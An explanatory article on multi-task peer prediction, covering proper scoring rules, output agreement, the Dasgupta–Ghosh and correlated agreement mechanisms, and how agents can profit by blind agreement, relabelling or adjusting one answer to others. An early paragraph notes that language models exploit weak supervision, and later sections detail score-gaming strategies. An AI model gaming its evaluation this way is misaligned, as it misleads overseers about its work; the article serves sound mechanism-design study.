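# Scoring mechanisms that compare reports across many tasks, and how agents can game them

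## Why answers are scored across many tasks

A multi-task scoring mechanism is a rule for paying or grading someone on a whole set of answers, usually by comparing them with other people's answers to the same questions. Economists and computer scientists developed this approach, which they call peer prediction, for situations where nobody has an answer key. Typical users are teachers of large online courses, who have students grade each other's essays, and crowdsourcing platforms, which pay strangers to label images or flag abusive posts.

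An answer key can be missing for different reasons. Whether a restaurant has a pleasant atmosphere is a matter of taste, with no correct answer. Even when a correct answer exists, finding it may take as much work as the task itself. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that a client who checked every worker's judgments would be redoing all the tasks. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction for testing and training language models, on the grounds that strong supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks and that models exploit weak supervision.

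Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, observes that a flat fee of a dollar per response leads some people to answer many questions without trying to answer any of them well. So the payment has to depend on the answers, and without an answer key, an answer can only be compared with other answers.

### Signals, reports and strategies

A *task* is one question or piece of work to be judged, and a *batch* is the set of tasks whose answers the mechanism scores together. An agent's *signal* is what the agent (a person or a program) privately learns by working on a task, for example "this essay is good". The agent's *report* is the answer it hands in, which may differ from its signal.

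A *strategy* is a rule that turns signals into reports, possibly with some randomness. For a yes/no task, two numbers describe a simple strategy: the chance of reporting "yes" after a "yes" signal, and the chance of reporting "yes" after a "no" signal. Honest reporting is (1, 0), and always reporting "yes" is (1, 1). A strategy profile lists one strategy for each agent, and it is an *equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own expected payment by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. In the theory, agents care about their payment and have no other stake in the reports, which excludes, for example, a reviewer who wants to send customers to a friend's restaurant.

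*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a small distribution of signals that is useful for worked examples. Two graders, Ann and Bob, read the same essay. Both find it good with probability 0.40, both find it bad with probability 0.30, and each of the two ways of disagreeing has probability 0.15. Each grader therefore finds an essay good 55% of the time. But if Ann finds it good, the chance that Bob does too is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, and if she finds it bad, the chance that he finds it good is about 33%. Peer prediction relies on this correlation between their signals.

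### Proper scoring rules

When the truth comes out later, as it does with tomorrow's weather, there is a standard way to pay for honest beliefs. A *scoring rule* takes a stated probability distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a payment. The rule is *proper* if stating one's real belief maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent had put on what happened:

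$$L(\sigma, q) = \log q(\sigma),$$

where $q$ is the stated distribution and $\sigma$ the outcome. If the agent really believes $p$, the expected payment is $\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\log q(\sigma)$. Stating $q$ in place of $p$ costs

$$\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\log\frac{p(\sigma)}{q(\sigma)},$$

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because $\log x \le x-1$ and so $\sum p\log(q/p) \le \sum (q-p) = 0$, and it is zero only when $q=p$. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects −0.61 (in natural logarithms) from saying 70%, and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%.

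Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their mechanism scores a forecast against a peer's report instead of an outcome. When Ann reports "good", the mechanism uses the distribution of signals, which must be known in advance, to turn her report into the forecast "73% that Bob says good". It then scores that forecast against what Bob says. If Bob is honest, Ann does best by being honest. After reading a good essay, she expects a score of −0.59 if she says it is good and −0.91 if she lies.

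Suppose both graders say "good" about every essay without reading any. Each gets log 0.73, or −0.32, every time, while honest graders average −0.61. Neither has a reason to switch, so this is also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than the honest one. This can happen even though the scoring rule is still proper, because the two graders can choose what Bob reports, while a forecaster can't choose the weather.

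### Output agreement and blind agreement

The simplest way to score an agent's report against a peer's is to reward a match. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) describes *output agreement* as giving two agents the same input and scoring them on how closely their responses agree. In its most basic form, the payment is 1 if the two reports are identical and 0 otherwise. The ESP game of 2004, which got players to label images for fun, worked this way.

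In the essay example, two honest graders match 70% of the time, so they earn an average of 0.70 per essay. Two graders who always say "yes, good" earn the maximum of 1. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this *blind agreement*: agents match each other with reports that ignore the tasks. Even if the two strategies earned the same, agents would still have a reason to prefer the constant answer, because it saves them the effort of reading carefully.

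Output agreement can also penalize honesty when everyone else is honest. Suppose two moderators both find an image clean 75% of the time, both find it violent 5% of the time, and disagree the remaining 20%, with each equally likely to be the one who sees violence. When one moderator sees violence, the chance that the other did too is only one in three, so reporting "clean" doubles the chance of a match. Honesty is an equilibrium under output agreement only if, whichever signal a moderator receives, the other most likely received the same one. This condition, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls self-dominating, is most likely to fail for rare and important findings.

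Players tend to report whatever they can count on the other player to know. Waggoner and Chen proved that output agreement elicits common knowledge rather than private signals. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic made a similar practical complaint, that the game encouraged "obvious" labels, which a language model could often predict from the labels already attached to the image.

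Better-designed payments on a single task do not remove blind agreement. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains that every scheme that relies on peers alone has uninformative equilibria, because if Bob's reports have nothing to do with the essays, Ann gains nothing by basing hers on the essays. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for two agents, one yes/no task and no reports beyond the signals themselves. In that setting, any mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

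### What a second task adds

When two graders' reports on a single essay match, the match doesn't show whether they graded honestly or gave the same grade without reading. A second essay makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. Ann's report on essay A can be compared with Bob's report on the same essay, and then with his report on a different essay, B. If both always say "good", their reports match every time in both comparisons. If both grade honestly, their reports match 70% of the time on the same essay, but on different essays they match only by luck, with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or about 50.5%.

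The second figure measures how much agreement comes from habit alone, and the scheme can subtract it. Honest graders then score about 0.195 per essay, while graders who don't read the essays score zero. Answering at random also scores zero, because two graders who each independently say "good" 80% of the time match on 68% of essays whether or not they are grading the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh built the first score of this type. It rewards agreement on a shared task and subtracts the agreement expected from reports on other tasks.

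### Garbling and the data processing inequality

Most later schemes generalise that subtraction. They pay for the strength of the statistical link between one agent's reports and a peer's, and they rely on a fact about such links. Any strategy other than honesty passes the signal through a further step that relabels it, blurs it or throws part of it away, and information theorists call such a step a garbling. It cannot add information about Bob's report, since Ann has no access to Bob's report except through her own signal. If $X$ is her signal, $X'$ her garbled report and $Y$ Bob's report, then a suitable measure $I$ of the link satisfies

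$$I(X';Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

The *data processing inequality* says that garbling a signal cannot increase its mutual information with another signal. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) uses this to build a general method that pays each agent a measure of mutual information between its report and a peer's. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) reduces the requirements on that measure to two: garbling by either agent never raises it, and it is zero when the reports are independent. The first property means that an agent gains nothing by misreporting, and the second means that agents earn nothing by agreeing without looking at the tasks.

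The classic measure is Shannon's mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}\Pr[x,y]\,\log\frac{\Pr[x,y]}{\Pr[x]\Pr[y]}.$$

Mutual information is also the average amount by which knowing $X$ improves a logarithmic score for predicting $Y$, so the older scoring rules and the newer recipe share the same basis. For the two honest graders, it is 0.079. If Ann reports good essays honestly but tosses a coin to grade the bad ones, it falls to 0.028, and if she always says "good", it falls to zero.

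Kong and Schoenebeck warned that their recipe contains some wishful thinking, because the formula needs the full joint distribution of reports and a teacher has only a stack of graded essays. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) shows what a limited number of tasks rules out. The probability of any particular sequence of reports on $d$ tasks is a product of $d$ joint probabilities, so the expected payment is always a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in those probabilities. Shannon's formula contains logarithms and is not such a polynomial, so no payment based on a fixed number of tasks can match it exactly in expectation. For polynomials that do have both properties, Kong proved a minimum number of tasks. When each agent chooses among $n$ possible answers, a payment that is not always zero in expectation needs at least $2n$ tasks, or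 four for yes/no questions. Schemes that use only two or three tasks either assume something in advance about how signals correlate or provide a weaker guarantee.

### Grades of truthfulness

The guarantees vary in strength. $E(F,G)$ is an agent's expected payment when it plays strategy $F$ and its peer plays $G$, and $H$ is the honest strategy.

| A mechanism is | if, for all strategies $F$ and $G$, |
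|---|---|
| truthful | $E(H,H) \ge E(F,H)$: honesty is a best response to honesty |
| informed truthful | $E(H,H) \ge E(F,G)$, and strictly greater whenever $F$ or $G$ ignores the signals |
| strongly truthful | $E(H,H) > E(F,G)$, except when both agents relabel the signals in the same way |
| dominantly truthful | $E(H,G) \ge E(F,G)$: honesty is a best response to anything |

With the essay numbers, output agreement is truthful but not informed truthful, because always reporting "good" scores 1 while honest reporting scores 0.70. Shnayder and colleagues introduced informed truthfulness as a practical compromise. It allows other strategies that use the signals to tie with honesty, but no strategy may score higher than honesty, and skipping the work must score lower.

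The exception for relabelling is hard to avoid. If Ann and Bob both write "bad" for every good essay and "good" for every bad one, their reports are as strongly linked as honest ones. A *detail-free* mechanism, which runs without advance knowledge of how signals are distributed, cannot distinguish the two cases. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no such mechanism can, in general, pay strictly more for honest reports than for relabelled ones. Shnayder and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, since relabelling takes coordination and gains the agents nothing.

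Dominant truthfulness doesn't imply informed truthfulness, as Kong's 2019 paper notes. Honesty can be each agent's best reply to whatever the others do, even if some joint departure from honesty pays them all more. The inequality in the table is also weak on its own, because a flat fee satisfies it. Kong's full definition adds that when at least one peer with relevant signals is honest, honesty must pay strictly more than any strategy except a relabelling.

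### One rule for every task, or one rule for the batch

All of these definitions depend on which strategies count, and here the theory made a simplification that took some years to come under scrutiny. A *consistent strategy* is one rule from signal to report, applied separately to every task. A *joint-task strategy* chooses all the reports together after seeing the signals of the whole batch. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, writes the consistent kind as a product over the $T$ tasks,

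$$\sigma(s)(r)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\hat\sigma(s^t)(r^t),$$

where $s^t$ and $r^t$ are the signal and the report on task $t$, and $\hat\sigma$ is the single rule behind them all. Take an agent who answers "high, low, high, low" on four tasks no matter what. On a batch where all four signals are "high", a consistent rule would have to turn "high" into "high" on the first task and into "low" on the second, with certainty both times. No single rule does that, so the pattern is a joint-task strategy.

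People don't need to be cunning to use such strategies. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, mention people who avoid giving the same letter five times in a row on multiple-choice tests, even when they believe it is right. Frongillo's examples are graders who would rather not fail everyone and conference reviewers who hesitate to reject every paper in their pile. The space of joint-task strategies is also far larger than that of consistent ones. Two numbers are enough to specify a consistent strategy for yes/no tasks, but a joint-task strategy for ten such tasks has to specify what to do with each of 1,024 signal patterns.

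The usual defence of the simplification is that tasks are randomly ordered. If each agent receives them in a separately shuffled sequence, Ann can't match her pattern of reports to Bob's. Shnayder and colleagues proved that under shuffling, an agent who uses different rules on different tasks earns the same on average as one who uses the mean of those rules throughout. The proof covers only scores whose expected value is linear in the probabilities of pairs of reports, and only rules that look at one signal at a time. It doesn't cover an agent who reads all the tasks before grading any, or Kong's 2019 mechanism, whose score is not linear and whose guarantees assumed consistent strategies.

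### Two assumptions about the tasks

Subtracting agreement between different tasks makes sense only if those tasks are comparable. The theory therefore assumes that the tasks are alike before anyone looks at them, meaning that the signals on each task come from the same joint distribution, independently of the other tasks. Kong's version lets agents disagree about what that distribution is, as long as they all regard the tasks as alike. A batch of essays on one question may come close to meeting this assumption. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) deals with batches that don't, such as questions about whether a restaurant is noisy, has wheelchair access or serves wine, where "yes" is much more likely for some than for others before anyone has visited.

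The other assumption is that an agent's only information about a task is the signal it receives. Zhang and Schoenebeck note that two tasks that give an agent the same signal must then be indistinguishable to that agent. For example, a student who has graded two essays "good" is assumed to know nothing else that separates them. Gao and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails because agents can notice other differences, such as one essay being twice as long as the other.

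## Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh modeled yes/no judgments, such as whether an image contains adult content, made by workers who choose how carefully to look. Every task has a true answer that the scorer never sees. A worker who makes no effort is right half the time. A worker who looks carefully is right more often, and the scorer doesn't need to know how much more often or which workers are more accurate.

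To pay Ann for one answer, the scorer compares her with Bob twice:

1. The scorer takes a task that both of them answered, the *bonus task*, and pays Ann 1 if their answers match.
2. The scorer takes another task that Ann answered and a different one that Bob answered, the *penalty tasks*, and deducts 1 if Ann's answer to hers equals Bob's answer to his.

With $a_k$ for Ann's answer on task $k$ and $b_k$ for Bob's, the payment is

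$$\mathbf 1[a_k=b_k]-\mathbf 1[a_\ell=b_m],\qquad k,\ell,m\ \text{all different},$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The penalty has to compare answers about different images, because comparing answers about the same image would count honest agreement against the workers. The workers must not know which task will serve as the bonus. Each answer also has to count towards the penalty as often as it counts towards the bonus. If an answer counted only towards the bonus, Ann could safely give whatever answer Bob usually gives.

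### A worked example

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true, and Ann and Bob are each right 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. On a shared task, they match with probability 0.68, because both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. On two different tasks, they match half the time. Honest work therefore earns an average of 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 per bonus task.

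| Ann | Bob | Match on the shared task | Match on different tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| always "yes" | always "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| tosses a coin | tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| always "yes" | honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| reverses her answers | honest | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| reverses her answers | reverses his answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

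The bottom row shows the relabelling that pays as much as honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky, and the row above shows how much an agent loses by trying it alone.

If Ann is right with probability $p$, Bob with probability $q$, and a share $h$ of the tasks have "yes" as their true answer, honest work earns

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,h(1-h).$$

Effort raises Ann's payment because the expression rises with $p$ whenever Bob does better than guessing. If she improves from 80% to 90%, her average goes from 0.18 to 0.24. But the payment shrinks when one answer is rare. If 95% of the images are clean, two workers with 80% accuracy each earn about 0.034, less than a fifth of the 0.18 they earn with evenly split answers, although looking at an image takes the same work. The client must therefore multiply all payments by a constant high enough to cover the cost of looking. If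 looking costs the worker one cent, the multiplier must be at least 5.6 cents with evenly split answers and about 29 cents with 95% clean images.

Shirking by everyone is still an equilibrium, as in every scheme that relies on peers alone, but here it pays less than honest work, unlike under output agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that Ann's peer is a trusted person who does the work and reports honestly, even if the scorer doesn't know who the trusted people are. But the result depends on a large enough multiplier. If one peer in a hundred is trustworthy and the rest toss coins, working raises Ann's average by 0.0018, and the client would have to scale payments up a hundredfold to make the work worth her while.

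### Averages and single payments

All these figures are averages, and a single payment varies a lot. For two honest workers in the example, a bonus task pays 1 with probability 0.34, nothing with probability 0.50, and −1 with probability 0.16. Two workers who always say "yes" get zero every time. A worker who cares only about never ending up below zero would prefer that both always say "yes".

The theory excludes such people by assuming that an agent's satisfaction rises in proportion to its score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* points out that this often fails in practice, since platforms pay bonuses above a cutoff and student graders care about letter grades. It finds that, without strong assumptions about the signals, no existing peer prediction scheme keeps honesty optimal for every agent who prefers more points to fewer. A lottery solves the problem in principle. The scorer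 rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, so only the average score matters. However, a single win or loss reveals little about how well the agent worked.

### More than two possible answers

Many tasks offer more than two answers, and the obvious extension is to keep rewarding identical ones. Shnayder and colleagues worked out when this is safe. They describe the link between two agents' signals with a *delta matrix*, which has one entry for each pair of answers:

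$$\Delta_{ij}=\Pr[\text{Ann sees } i,\ \text{Bob sees } j]-\Pr[\text{Ann sees } i]\,\Pr[\text{Bob sees } j].$$

An entry is positive if the pair occurs on the same task more often than it would by chance. Each row and column sums to zero because the two terms have the same row and column totals. In the yes/no example, the joint probabilities are 0.34 for each kind of agreement and 0.16 for each kind of disagreement, so the matrix has 0.09 on the diagonal and −0.09 elsewhere. The two positive entries sum to 0.18, which is the payment for honest reporting.

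Rewarding identical answers works if the diagonal entries are positive and all others are negative, so that seeing one answer makes every different answer from the peer less likely. Shnayder and colleagues call such a setting categorical. They would expect this when workers label whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but not when the labels include both "ape" and "monkey", since a worker who sees an ape has reason to think that someone else will say "monkey".

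Take three labels, "ape", "monkey" and "leopard", in that order, with these joint probabilities for two honest workers and the delta matrix that follows from them:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.16&0.12&0.02\\0.12&0.16&0.02\\0.02&0.02&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.07&0.03&-0.10\\0.03&0.07&-0.10\\-0.10&-0.10&0.20\end{pmatrix}.$$

When only identical labels score, honest workers earn 0.34, the sum of the diagonal. If both write "ape" for apes and monkeys alike, they also earn the two entries of 0.03, for a total of 0.40. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because Ann loses by merging the labels on her own, but the workers earn more if they both merge them.

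The same trick can also work when reports are grades on a scale. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five. On the longer scales, when one student gave a 2, another was typically more likely to give a 3.

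### Correlated agreement

The *correlated agreement* mechanism solves this by changing what counts as a match. It keeps the bonus and penalty tasks, but a pair of reports scores 1 if its entry in the delta matrix is positive, and 0 otherwise. An "ape" from Ann and a "monkey" from Bob now count as agreeing, so the workers don't need to merge the labels themselves.

The proof that honesty can't be beaten takes only a few lines. Let $S(r,s)$ be the score for reports $r$ and $s$, and let $F$ and $G$ be the rules by which Ann and Bob turn signals into reports, each applying one rule throughout. On the bonus task, the signals $i$ and $j$ occur together with their joint probability. On the penalty tasks they are unrelated, so they occur together with the product of their separate probabilities. The reports, and therefore the score, depend on the signals in the same way in both comparisons. Subtracting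 one from the other gives

$$E(F,G)=\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\,S\big(F(i),G(j)\big).$$

If both are honest, the score is 1 exactly where $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, and the expected payment is the sum of all the positive entries. Any other pair of rules also multiplies each entry by 0 or 1 and adds up the results. No choice of zeros and ones can give more than picking every positive entry and leaving out every negative one, so

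$$E(F,G)\le\sum_{\Delta_{ij}>0}\Delta_{ij}=E(H,H).$$

A randomized rule earns an average of what fixed rules earn, so it can't do better either. If Ann reports the same thing whatever she sees, the score depends only on Bob's signal $j$. Every entry in column $j$ then gets the same multiplier, and because each column adds up to zero, the expected payment is zero. Honest reporting earns a positive amount if the signals are correlated at all.

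This makes correlated agreement informed truthful for every distribution of signals, but not dominantly truthful. If Bob reverses his yes/no answers, an honest Ann scores −0.18 on average and would score higher by reversing hers too.

The scorer needs to know only the signs of the delta matrix. Shnayder and colleagues note that agents can therefore differ in skill, as long as the same pairs of answers are positively correlated for any two agents. The agents need to know even less, because they can just report what they see if they trust the scorer to have the signs right.

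### Ties that no score matrix can break

With the animal photos, honest workers now earn 0.40, but so do workers who merge apes and monkeys. Ann can also swap the two labels while Bob stays honest, and both still earn the same. The labels are interchangeable in the scoring because their rows of the matrix have the same signs. Always writing "ape" still earns zero, because against an honest Bob it scores on 60% of both the bonus tasks and the penalty comparisons. The mechanism is therefore informed truthful here, but not strongly truthful. This is a real loss for a client who wants apes told from monkeys, because a worker who needs a second look to tell them apart earns nothing extra for it.

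A cleverer table of scores wouldn't help. Let $a$ be the score for two reports of "ape", $d$ the score for two reports of "monkey", and $b$ and $c$ the scores for the two mixed pairs. Strong truthfulness imposes two kinds of condition:

- Ann must lose by swapping the labels while Bob is honest. Since 0.07 is larger than 0.03, this requires $a+d>b+c$.
- The pair must lose by writing "ape" for both animals, and also by writing "monkey" for both. Adding these two requirements makes every score that involves "leopard" cancel, and leaves $b+c>a+d$.

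Shnayder and colleagues proved that the two can't both hold for any delta matrix of the same shape, even when the scorer knows the exact probabilities.

Grades on a scale can avoid this problem. Suppose that each grade from 1 to 5 is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours. A report of 1 then scores when the other student reports 1 or 2, and a report of 2 scores when the other student reports 1, 2 or 3. A student who reports 1 instead of 2 therefore loses the score from matches with 3. In the data from online courses, about half of the 104 questions had no two grades with the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. On those questions, merging grades never scores as well as honest reporting, though in special cases two agents can still match the honest score by relabelling grades in different ways.

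### Estimating the matrix from the reports

For a yes/no question, the scorer can determine all four signs by assuming only that honest workers agree more often than chance. The scorer then needs just three tasks, one fewer than Kong's minimum for a scorer who knows nothing about the signals. Without the assumption, honest answers might be negatively correlated, in which case honesty would earn less than zero while a constant answer would earn zero.

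With five grades there are 25 signs, and the scorer may not know them all. Shnayder and colleagues give a detail-free version that learns the signs from the reports. The scorer randomly splits the tasks into two halves, estimates the delta matrix from each, and scores each half using the signs from the other. The split prevents the scorer from rewarding noise. Two people who toss coins on twenty tasks will usually agree or disagree slightly more than chance predicts. If the scorer estimated the signs from those same twenty tasks, it would treat that accident as a real correlation and pay for it.

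A wrong sign can make dishonesty profitable. If bad luck in the sample made the ape–monkey entry look negative, the scorer would be back to rewarding identical labels, and merging would earn 0.06 more than honesty. In this example a few hundred images in each half are enough to get that sign right about 98% of the time. The general guarantee has two tolerances: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no pair of strategies earns more than $\epsilon$ above honesty, and ignoring the signals earns strictly less than honesty. For $n$ possible answers, the number of tasks that suffices grows as

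$$\frac{n^3\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Doubling the number of answers multiplies the required number of tasks by eight, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by four. The proof doesn't specify the constant factor. If it were 1, three answers, $\epsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence would require about 32,000 tasks, far more than anyone grades in a course. The bound is cautious because it ensures accurate estimates of all the entries, when only their signs matter and a wrong sign on an entry close to zero does little harm.

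Agents can't gain by manipulating the scoring matrix, even though their own reports now determine it. As before, their expected payment is a sum of some entries of the true $\Delta$, whatever matrix of zeros and ones $S$ they bring about and whatever rules they then follow. This payment can't exceed the sum of the positive entries, which honest reports earn once the scorer has the right signs.

But they can still do damage without losing anything. A worker who reverses every yes/no answer on his own earns −0.18 when the scorer knows the signs. He earns the full 0.18 when the scorer estimates them from his reports and a peer's, because his answers then correlate positively with the opposite answers from the peer. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in federated learning, where several organisations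 train one model together without pooling their data. Each participant reports the direction, up or down, in which it would move each of the model's parameters. One participant out of five sent reversed directions, which made the shared model less accurate, and correlated agreement still paid it in full.

Witt and colleagues went back to rewarding identical reports, which requires the categorical condition and an honest majority but no estimate. They tested this on the joint fine-tuning of language models in four fields, including medicine and finance. The categorical condition held in all ten rounds of training. Participants who did no work scored about zero, and those who reversed their reports scored well below zero.

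### Why one rule per task seemed enough

The proof for correlated agreement assumes that Ann applies the same rule to all her tasks. Shnayder and colleagues justify this assumption with the averaging result mentioned earlier, which depends on random task order and linear scoring.

Let Ann use rule $F^k$ on the $k$-th of her $m$ tasks, where $F^k_{ir}$ is the chance that she reports $r$ after seeing $i$. Bob has his own list of rules $G^1,\dots,G^m$, but he receives the tasks in a shuffled order $\pi$, so Ann's $k$-th task is number $\pi(k)$ on his list. Pick a shared task at random. The chance that Ann reports $r$ on it and Bob reports $s$ is

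$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i,j}\Pr[i,j]\,F^k_{ir}\,G^{\pi(k)}_{js}.$$

Now average over all possible shuffles. Each of Bob's rules is equally likely to land on Ann's $k$-th task, so $G^{\pi(k)}$ turns into the average of his rules, $\bar G$, which is the same for every $k$. Only Ann's rules still vary with $k$, and summing over the tasks averages them too:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pr[i,j]\,\bar F_{ir}\,\bar G_{js}.$$

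The same steps work for reports on two different tasks, with the product of the separate probabilities in place of the joint one. Because scoring is linear, the expected payment is a weighted sum of these two kinds of probability. Ann therefore earns the same as she would by using $\bar F$ on every task, and the theorem already applies to $\bar F$.

For example, suppose Ann answers "yes" to the first half of her tasks and "no" to the rest, without looking at them. Averaged over the random task order, her strategy is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each task, which earns zero. The shuffle is essential because if she and Bob received the tasks in the same order, they could both follow this pattern and match every time.

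The argument also assumes that tasks look alike in advance. Dasgupta and Ghosh warned that workers who can identify the hard tasks will put less effort into them. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* adapts correlated agreement to batches containing different kinds of tasks. The argument doesn't cover an agent who reads the whole batch before answering, and such an agent can earn more under correlated agreement than by reporting honestly.

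## Adjusting one answer in the light of the others

According to Frongillo, graders who avoid failing everyone are adjusting their grades to fit what they expect a batch to contain, so their report on one essay depends on their signals from the others. Zhang and Schoenebeck were the first to study whether multi-task scoring still rewards honesty when agents can adjust their reports this way. They found that correlated agreement may not reward honesty, even if every other agent is honest and the scorer knows exactly how signals are distributed.

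### A counterexample to correlated agreement

Suppose two moderators sort posts into threats (answer 1), spam (answer 2) and harmless posts (answer 3). Their signals have these joint probabilities:

| | Bob sees a threat | Bob sees spam | Bob sees a harmless post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees a threat | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Ann sees spam | 0.035 | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.40 |
| Ann sees a harmless post | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

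Threats are rare and hard to recognise. When Ann sees one, Bob also sees one only 20% of the time, but that is twice his usual rate. Every matching pair of signals occurs more often than chance and every other pair less often, so the delta matrix is positive only for matching pairs, and only identical reports score. Honest moderators earn 0.29 on average.

Now let both moderators judge the same two posts. The scorer picks one at random as the bonus task and uses the other as the penalty task. Ann gains 1 if her report on the bonus post matches Bob's report on it, and loses 1 if it matches Bob's report on the other post. Bob is honest. If Ann sees $i$ on the first post and $j$ on the second, and reports $r$ and $r'$, her expected payment under Zhang and Schoenebeck's formula is

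$$\frac12\sum_k\big(\Pr[k\mid i]-\Pr[k\mid j]\big)\big(S(r,k)-S(r',k)\big).$$

Here $\Pr[k\mid i]$ is the chance that Bob sees $k$ on a post where Ann sees $i$, and $S$ is 1 for identical reports and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Ann sees a threat on the first post and spam on the second. For her report on the first post, the comparison comes out as follows:

| Ann's report on the first post | Chance that Bob says the same about the first post | Chance that Bob says it about the second post | Difference |
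|---|---|---|---|
| threat | 0.20 | 0.0875 | 0.1125 |
| spam | 0.35 | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| harmless | 0.45 | 0.1625 | 0.2875 |

On the second post, "spam" is her best report, with a difference of 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. Each post is the bonus task half the time, so she earns an average of (0.1125 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.256, by reporting honestly. If she instead reports "harmless" on the first post and "spam" on the second, she earns an average of (0.2875 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.344.

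"Harmless" was always the answer most likely to match Bob's report on the first post. The penalty normally makes it a bad choice, because Bob calls half of all posts harmless. But Ann has seen the penalty post, and it looked like spam to her, so she knows Bob will probably call it spam too. The chance that he calls it harmless has dropped from 50% to about 16%. The expected penalty for saying "harmless" has mostly disappeared, so she can safely report the more common answer.

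If the other post looks harmless, she calls the threat spam for the same reason, which raises her payment from 0.22 to 0.275. When she sees spam and a harmless post, honesty is best, and when both posts look alike to her, no pair of reports earns anything on average. Over all batches, changing threats in these two ways earns 0.3025, about 4% more than honesty. The gain is small, but the client loses nearly all of Ann's information about threats. She reports a threat only when she sees two at once, so the share of posts she marks as threats falls from 10% to 1%.

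No consistent strategy does this, because the false answer has to depend on the other signal. If Ann called every threat harmless, she would gain when the other post was spam but lose more when it was harmless, and her average would drop to 0.275.

Zhang and Schoenebeck found their counterexamples by generating random distributions with three possible answers and trying every pair of reports. They used two tasks, whereas correlated agreement usually takes Ann's penalty report from a third. Even with the third task, misreporting can still raise an agent's expected payment. Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which both agents answer tasks A, B and C, and the scorer uses one as the bonus task and takes one agent's penalty report from each of the other two. If Ann sees one threat and two spam posts in such a batch, calling the threat harmless raises her expected payment from 0.171 to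 0.229.

Shuffling the tasks doesn't help here either, because Ann is reacting to what she saw, not to its place in the sequence. The proof for correlated agreement assumes that the signal behind Ann's report is unrelated to the signal behind Bob's penalty report. This assumption fails once Ann has looked at Bob's penalty task and adjusted her report to it.

Agents can't gain from this deviation on yes/no questions. If Ann sees "yes" on one task and "no" on the other, Bob's report on the second is likely to be "no", which makes "yes" an even better report on the first. With only two possible answers, the second signal gives her more reason to report the first honestly.

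### Taking the penalty report from an unseen task

The repair changes how the scorer selects tasks and leaves the scoring table alone:

1. The scorer shuffles the tasks separately for each agent before handing them out.
2. After collecting the reports, the scorer draws a bonus task at random from those that both agents answered.
3. The scorer draws a penalty task at random from those that Bob answered and Ann did not.
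4. Ann's payment is the score for her bonus report against Bob's bonus report, minus the score for the same report of hers against Bob's penalty report.

Ann now has no signal about the penalty task. Whatever else is in her batch, the chance that Bob calls that post a threat, spam or harmless is 0.10, 0.40 or 0.50. If she sees a threat on the bonus task, her options are:

| Ann's report | Chance of a match on the bonus task | Chance of a match on the penalty task | Expected payment |
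|---|---|---|---|
| threat | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| spam | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| harmless | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Honesty is again her best strategy, whether the rest of her batch is spam, threats or harmless posts. The same is true for her other two signals, where honest reports earn 0.35 for spam and 0.28 for a harmless post. Her overall average is still 0.29. Using her bonus report twice also resolves an older concern about balance, because every report that can earn a bonus now has its own penalty comparison.

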